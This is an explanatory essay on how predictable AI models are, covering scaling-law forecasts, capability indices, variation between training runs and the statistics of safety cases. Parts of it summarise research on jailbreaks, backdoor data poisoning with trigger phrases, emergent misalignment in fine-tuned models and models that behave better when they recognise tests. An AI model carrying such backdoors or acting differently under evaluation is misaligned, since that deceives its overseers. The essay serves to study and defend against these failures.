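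Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre's data and a second project, DataDecide. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in DataDecide but changed direction in Gadre's data, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Part of the 61% may therefore come from how researchers run these tests. Lourie and colleagues say that the laws are unreliable "under current practice" and that better methods may fix some of the problems. Small models also guess on hard tasks, so a study of larger ones might find clean trends on more tasks.

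Two studies from 2026 get better forecasts by using separate curves for each task. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits two curves for each of 17 tasks, instead of using the general loss. One predicts the loss on the task's correct answers from compute, and the other predicts accuracy from that loss. The researchers then average the 17 predictions and rescale the result to estimate CORE, a score covering 22 tasks. For a model left out of every fit, they predicted 0.3837 and measured 0.3865, with an uncertainty of 0.0015.

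*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) covers one training run of a 7-billion-weight model. The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and used them to predict scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. They compared predictions based on general loss, compute, and a proxy calculated from examples of expert performance on the task. The proxy predicted accuracy better than loss or compute did. The researchers' explanation is that loss and compute are the same for every task, so their relationship to any one task is more likely to drift as training continues.

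### Averaging over benchmarks

The CORE forecast benefits from averaging as well as from separate curves. Suppose each new model would score 3 points higher than the last on every benchmark, except that each benchmark's peculiarities add an independent random shift with a standard deviation of 6 points. On any single benchmark, the new model then scores lower than the old one 31% of the time. The average shift over 25 benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the average score falls only 0.6% of the time.

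The 3 points don't average out because all the benchmarks share them. A fluctuation shared by all the molecules in a gas would make its pressure unpredictable, but the shared part of benchmark scores is what we want to measure. Averaging works here because the scores have a lot in common. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in 2024 that a single underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in public models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and three factors for about 97%. They used such factors to forecast larger models' results on harder tasks, including some that others had described as emergent.

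*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests how well a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others. The researchers hid a random half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this ten times. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score, which is accurate enough to save money on testing. The other 14 were harder to predict. The study also filled gaps in the records of existing models, which is easier than forecasting a new model's scores.

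Published averages of benchmark scores are smooth partly because researchers choose which benchmarks to include. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested models on eleven benchmarks and kept the eight whose scores clearly rose with compute. Scores on COPA, one of the three dropped, also rose, but it has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of 4.8 points. If COPA had been averaged with the other eight, it would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance. Dropping it is sensible for comparing training methods, but it matters for forecasting that such an average leaves out tasks because they were hard to predict.

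### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The broadest average in regular use is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version that links 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. If the same models score much lower on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder, and a good score on it counts for more. A plain average wouldn't work over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and developers don't test every model on every benchmark.

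Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three at once from the scores. Only differences in capability affect the fit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

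A steady rise in the index can look like a sudden breakthrough on one benchmark and slow progress on another, because their slopes differ. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. The same climb takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. At the recent rate of progress, 14 points a year, a series of models that starts at 50% on both would reach about 95% on ARC-AGI a year later but only 75% on WeirdML.

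#### The trend and its breaks

The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily with time. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen along a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. All thirteen reasoning models that set a record between then and June 2026 scored within about two points of the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it for simple forecasts like this and for detecting sudden accelerations.

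Scores before September 2024 also rose in a fairly straight line, but by only 6 points a year. Extending that line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. No one could have predicted the change from the earlier scores, and it is hard to date even in hindsight. An earlier Epoch analysis put it in April 2024 rather than September.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, that the smooth industry trend hides separate changes at different companies. By this account, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The industry trend changed only once because it follows whichever company is ahead. It averages over benchmarks but takes the maximum over models, and nobody could have used it alone to predict when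 Anthropic would speed up.

In September 2026, Epoch forecast a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% chance that a record-setting model would score between about 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter two days later. That was six points above the trend, or about five months of progress, and at the top of the interval.

The true lead may be smaller. Epoch has changed how it fits the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, and the September forecast used the older method. Epoch has published scores of both 166 and 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If revisions added a similar three points to Fable 5.2's score, its true lead over the forecast would be about half as large.

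### Mythos and narrower averages

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead.

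The jump was easy to miss at first. Scores on several of the benchmarks used to compare the two models were already close to the maximum, and the gap became clear only with newer, harder tests. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

The size of the jump depended on the skill, even within cybersecurity. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

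Epoch could not say how large the advance was in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, because every benchmark for finding them was saturated. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so more spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

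A seven-month lead would have been hard to predict from general scores. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described as in the same class as Mythos Preview, scored only half a point above the general trend in June. If Mythos Preview had already reached that score in April, it would have been less than three months ahead on the general index.

A model's scores on indices for other fields also differ. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. An Anthropic model with a lower overall score beats it in software engineering. Narrow indices also use less data. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Astra at 171 on the cybersecurity index in October but warn that some models' scores on that index come from only a few tests.

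Broad averages are thus easier to forecast than narrow ones, at least between changes in how developers train models, but they are less informative about any particular use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as writing exploits, are mostly narrow. A software company that trusted the exploit trend in April 2026 would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November, and would have planned its security work seven months too late.

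## Do networks with the same average score behave alike?

Two one-litre samples of air at the same temperature and pressure are interchangeable. They fill a tyre equally well, although no molecule in one moves exactly like a molecule in the other. If neural networks were interchangeable in this way, a developer could test one and rely on the results for any other trained the same way.

### A hundred copies of BERT

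*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) compared 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers started each copy from the same weights and trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

On a standard test of 9,815 questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, which exposes shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the sentences share the same words will answer that it does. On sentences of this type, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

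The copies were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. They differed on sentences where the shared-words shortcut fails. Such sentences are rare in ordinary training data, so a copy that relies on the shortcut scores almost as well on the standard test as one that doesn't. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies with and without the shortcut lie in separate valleys of the loss surface.

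### Many solutions with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on data like the training data. The paper illustrates the problem with a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts determine only this difference.

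If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, a disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 fits the early data as well as one with β = 0.3 and D = 10. But at the peak, 1.5% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second.

Many settings of a network's weights can likewise fit the same training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from different random seeds. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

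The researchers found the same problem in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies of the system. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Making networks larger doesn't necessarily make them behave alike. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer of frozen random features, in the limit where the width and the amount of data grow together. In this limit, the networks all have almost the same average error, but any two compute functions that differ nearly as much as their equal scores allow. A small shift of all the inputs, chosen to harm one network, roughly triples its error but hardly affects the other.

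### Independent mistakes

Sometimes the differences between runs are harmless. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Some networks could have been better than others, or they could have just happened to do well on the 10,000 test images.

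To find out, Jordan treated each image as a biased coin. If a fraction εᵢ of the runs get image i wrong, and mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the measured value. The small excess in the measured variance is an estimate of how much the networks differ in true accuracy, equivalent to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Results on individual images are also consistent with independence. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did.

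The test images behave much like the molecules of a thin gas. Nobody can predict from the seed which images a network will get wrong, but the total number of errors hardly changes between runs. Picking the best of many runs therefore gains almost nothing. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

Jordan found two exceptions. When fine-tuning is unstable, as it was for a large version of BERT, runs differ greatly in true accuracy. Runs also differ more when the test images come from another source. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan doesn't know why. A shortcut like BERT's would produce this pattern, because a network that relies on one gets many similar inputs wrong together.

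### Language models from different seeds

Studies of language models also find that averages stay steady while details vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was consistent across random seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

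Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa values of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-choice test where two guessers would agree 25% of the time, two networks with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that different runs from the same collection of models gave to the next token. The probabilities were similar for frequent tokens but not for rare ones. For rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again but the smallest ones did not, so scale may reduce these differences.

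The average loss doesn't show most of the differences between networks. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), five training runs of a small model with different random seeds had losses within a few hundredths of a nat of one another on most collections of text. But on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of their losses was 0.17 nats.

#### Which attacks succeed

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They took 75 models, each with a billion weights, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, and measured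 how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreaks.

| What two models shared | Correlation of their failure rates across jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same text changed which jailbreaks worked nearly as much as pretraining on different text did. The same type of attack was most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. Reusing the seed raised the correlation between runs only slightly, to 0.844. Runs with the same seed can still differ because processors don't always perform calculations in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can grow during training.

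A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of jailbreaks that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. The choice of text also affected a model's average failure rate more than the pretraining run did. But a developer who fixes the weaknesses found in one model can't assume a retrained model has the same ones, and Chang and colleagues say the retrained model may need its own attack testing. They don't know whether much larger models differ as much. Other researchers pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, and each took about 15,000 processor-hours.

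### Skills that only some runs learn

Differences between runs can also be all-or-nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not.

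Suppose a training run scores 95% if it learns a skill and 5% if it doesn't, and larger networks are more likely to learn it.

| Relative size | Runs that learn the skill | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 27 points |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 41 points |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 45 points |
| 8 | 70% | 68% | 41 points |
| 16 | 90% | 86% | 27 points |

The mean rises smoothly, but no run ever scores close to 50%. A developer who trains one network at each size will usually see a sudden jump from 5% to 95%, at a size that depends on luck. In 41% of such series, the skill disappears again at a larger size. A longer test would only measure one run's 5% or 95% more precisely. Small magnets behave similarly when cooled below a critical temperature. Each becomes magnetised in one of two directions, so the average over many magnets is near zero even though every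 one is magnetised.

Zhao and colleagues found two clusters in a language model as well. They reset the last part of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies with half a billion weights scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher.

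Larger networks don't always behave more alike, though. The researchers also trained 80 small transformers at each size to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both of two grammatical rules. On sentences where the rules give different answers, three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

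These results bear on the dispute over emergent abilities. Strict scoring does not fully explain the jumps, since the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. A jump in one series of models also does not show that the skill needs a network of that size. In the addition task, some runs succeeded once networks reached a minimum size, well below the size at which most runs did. The split could not be seen in the language models' training loss, which had a single peak in its distribution across seeds.

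### A few documents among millions

A gas is also steady because no single molecule has much effect. Adding one molecule to a litre of air raises the pressure by about one part in 2.5 × 10²², and adding it to two litres at the same pressure has half the effect. If training documents worked the same way, a fixed number of them would have less effect as datasets grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more ordinary text, but the number of planted documents was 100, 250 or 500 at every model size. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave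 normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no successful attack with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop that did not weaken the effect.

So few documents hardly affect the average loss on ordinary text, just as one molecule hardly affects a gas. But they do affect the response to the trigger phrase. This is probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so training on more ordinary text does little to change what the model has learned about it. In wide-network theory, the kernel that links ordinary text to the trigger is close to zero. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset some of the dilution.

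A seed crystal in supercooled water is a closer comparison than a molecule in a gas. The crystal grows only if it exceeds a critical size, which doesn't depend on the amount of water. Unlike ice, the planted behaviour didn't spread, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

The result may not hold for every behaviour. Souly and colleagues studied a simple one and did not test whether it would survive the usual later stages of training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, for a more complex behaviour, even tens of thousands of planted documents had little effect by the end of later training.

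Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, has given similar results. In 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (2026) found that whether a model acquired the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The number did not determine how strong the behaviour then was. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports cases in which adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples strengthened their effect.

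### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. Misaligned answers made up about 20% of its responses to a set of these questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026).

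The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that it didn't occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on other narrow subjects can have the same effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects.

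In a gas with short-range forces, a disturbance in one corner has little immediate effect on the rest. A network's answers are not separated in this way, because they all depend on the same weights.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across seeds in only two of the twelve open models they tested. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping training earlier often prevented the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. The effect seems real but far from universal, so a developer would have to test for it in each model.

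In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates often misbehaved in very different ways. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on that question beforehand.

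### What separate runs have in common

Separately trained networks also have much in common. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers its neurons produce when given that input. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model handles text and another images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

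*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged part of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that larger models can score higher on common measures of similarity for purely statistical reasons. Once the researchers corrected for this, most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours remained. Two models might both place "violin" nearest to "cello" but at different distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably between separate runs.

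Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that they represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (a similarity of 0.86 against 0.61), so some of the resemblance comes from the shared design rather than learning.

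Some patterns of learning do repeat from run to run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a temporary dip during training, when a model does worse than chance on a task involving a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine runs examined, which differed in seed, data order or starting weights. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested models from three seeds on many points of grammar and found that most results hardly depended on the seed. The few that varied more tended to involve constructions the models handled poorly overall.

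When a training recipe is repeated with different random seeds, some traits can stay the same while others vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs, differing only in seed, that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. All three models reasoned in Greek every time and at about the same length, but the share of answers that left out the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. From a single run, the researchers could not have told which traits depended on the seed.

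## Does a predictable average bound the rare failures a safety case must rule out?

Separately trained networks differ in the questions they get wrong and the attacks that work on them, so a developer has to make a safety case for the particular network it plans to release. In the case, the developer names the unacceptable outcomes, gives evidence that they are improbable enough, and explains how the evidence supports that conclusion. How improbable they must be depends on how much harm one failure could do and how often the system will run.

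The best-known target, cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. This is less extreme than it looks, because it leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

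A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day will answer about 3.7 trillion in ten years. To expect fewer than one catastrophic answer in that time, the probability of a catastrophic answer must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per query. Most failures are far less serious. Getting the date of a battle wrong a million times a day, for example, would not invalidate any safety case.

### Ten thousand clean tests

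Suppose a developer draws 10,000 queries at random from real use, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model fails on a random query with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. At 95% confidence, n tests without a failure therefore rule out any failure probability above about 3/n, which is 3 in 10,000 here. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

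For 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate that high would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but these tests can't establish that.

The same rule shows how many tests any target requires. To show that a model will fail at most once, on average, in its next N queries, a developer must lower the bound to 1/N. That takes 3N tests without a failure, three times as many queries as the claim covers. For the chatbot above, that means thirty years' worth of traffic.

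Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them on the evidence. If the observer starts with no knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. Its chance of running for another t₀ hours is therefore one half. If we count queries instead of hours, a model that has answered 10,000 queries without a failure has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through a day of a billion queries without one.

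In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take for aircraft. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight corresponds to one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate.

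Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

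Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and send them a billion queries. Looking back on their paper about twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the tester can trust the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an output was correct. For a billion chatbot answers, the oracle has to be another program, usually another language model. If it misses an entire kind of harmful answer, a billion clean tests provide no evidence about that kind.

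Butler and Finelli made one exception to their pessimism, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same reliability falls to 1.3 years. An AI system that makes a few critical decisions a year might qualify if its developer could invent billions of realistic test cases.

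A test also has to include the kinds of query on which the model fails. If a model always fails on a kind that makes up one query in 100,000, a test of 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no queries of that kind, but a day of a billion queries includes about 10,000. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) finds that forecasts that extrapolate from the worst test results can be too low in this situation.

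### What prior knowledge can add

Knowledge from outside the tests can raise confidence, and the Bayesian calculation shows how much of it a developer would need. In a simple version, prior belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free running. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). Someone who wants an even chance of another million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, needs prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence.

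Such belief could come from a developer's record with earlier products. If a method has worked n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it would take about a thousand to reach 99.9%. Littlewood and Strigini add that even this holds only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, and they say nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The objection is at least as strong for AI models, which developers often change greatly between generations.

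Bridge builders get much of their confidence from safety margins. If a beam holds twice its working load, they can be fairly sure it will hold under ordinary traffic, because a beam responds continuously to load. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that it usually has no identifiable stress that a tester could increase. Similarly, there is no agreed measure of how much load a prompt puts on a language model.

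Knowing a system's structure could help far more. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives a deliberately simple example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but a tester who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total.

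The saving depends on independence, which Butler and Finelli doubted. Engineers had hoped to build extremely reliable software by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. The system's reliability then depends on how often the versions fail together, and nobody can measure that by experiment when the rates are so low. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even teams that never communicate produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

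Two automatic checks on a chatbot's answers would have the same problem. Suppose each misses 1% of harmful answers. If the misses are independent, only 0.01% of harmful answers get past both. But suppose 2% of harmful answers are hard to recognise, and each check independently misses half of those and none of the others. Each check still misses 1% on average, but 0.5% get past both, fifty times as many.

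Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence, but not dramatically more. They later stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often credit them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also came to put more weight on the probability that a program has no faults. If an engineer is justifiably 99% sure of that, the chance of a failure is at most 1% however long the program runs. But "no faults" means that the program matches a precise specification. Engineers can write one for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, but nobody has written a complete one for a harmless conversation.

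### What an average implies

Suppose a developer knew from a law of averages, without running any tests, that a model's mean failure probability over all queries was exactly 10⁻⁴.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. By Markov's inequality, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at least a can't exceed the mean elicitation probability divided by a. If the mean is 10⁻⁴, at most 1% of queries can have an elicitation probability of 10⁻² or higher. The average energy of a gas limits the share of very fast molecules in the same way, and both limits are loose.

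| Elicitation probability of at least | Largest possible share of queries | Number in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 million |
| 1% | 1% | 10 million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 100% | 0.01% | 100,000 |

Suppose model A fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ on every query, while model B always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. Both have a mean failure rate of 10⁻⁴, and a tester who gives them each query only once will see the same failure rate in both, however many queries the test includes.

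The models differ when someone repeats a query. If the developer samples three answers and goes with the majority, Model A's failure rate drops to about 3 in 100 million, while Model B's stays at 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants a harmful answer from Model A needs about 10,000 attempts on average, and another 10,000 for the next one. Finding a bad query for Model B by random search also takes about 10,000 attempts, but that query then works every time, and anyone can post it online. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models of this second type, which produced normal text until a trigger phrase appeared.

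The average loss, which developers can forecast best, is even less informative about rare failures. Suppose a flaw raises a model's loss by 10 nats on one token in a million. For example, a model that almost always began its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal might now do so only about once in 22,000 times. The average loss over all tokens would still rise by only 10⁻⁵ nats.

A typical error in fitting a scaling law is around 0.01 nats, a thousand times larger. Even the unusually accurate forecast for the Delphi model was off by about 0.004 nats. A 10-nat flaw would have to affect one token in a thousand to move the average by 0.01 nats. A model can therefore match its forecast loss almost perfectly whether or not it has the flaw.

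### Sums and single events

For gases, averages obey much stronger bounds than Markov's inequality, such as the exponential bound on how unevenly the molecules can fill a box. The same mathematics applies to a chatbot, but there it limits the number of failures in a day. If a billion queries are independent and each fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the daily total will be 100,000, give or take about 300, so a developer could forecast it to within 1%.

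A safety case that must rule out even one catastrophic answer requires the total number of such answers to be zero. With more queries, that total becomes more predictable relative to its size, but it is also less likely to be zero, because each query is another chance of failure.

Queries are also less independent than the molecules of a thin gas. If Model B's bad queries all concern one obscure chemical, and a factory accident puts that chemical in the news, their share might rise from 0.01% to 1% overnight. The model would then fail ten million times a day instead of 100,000, with no change to its weights. When an AI agent carries out a long task by itself, its steps also depend on one another, because one bad step can lead to others. Even if the steps were independent, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per step would mean that about 10% of thousand-step tasks contain a failure.

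The biggest difference from a gas is that people can choose their queries. Someone looking for a jailbreak is searching for the query with the highest elicitation probability, whereas nobody can pick the fastest molecule out of a bottle of air. A model's average over tests will also differ from its average in use if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

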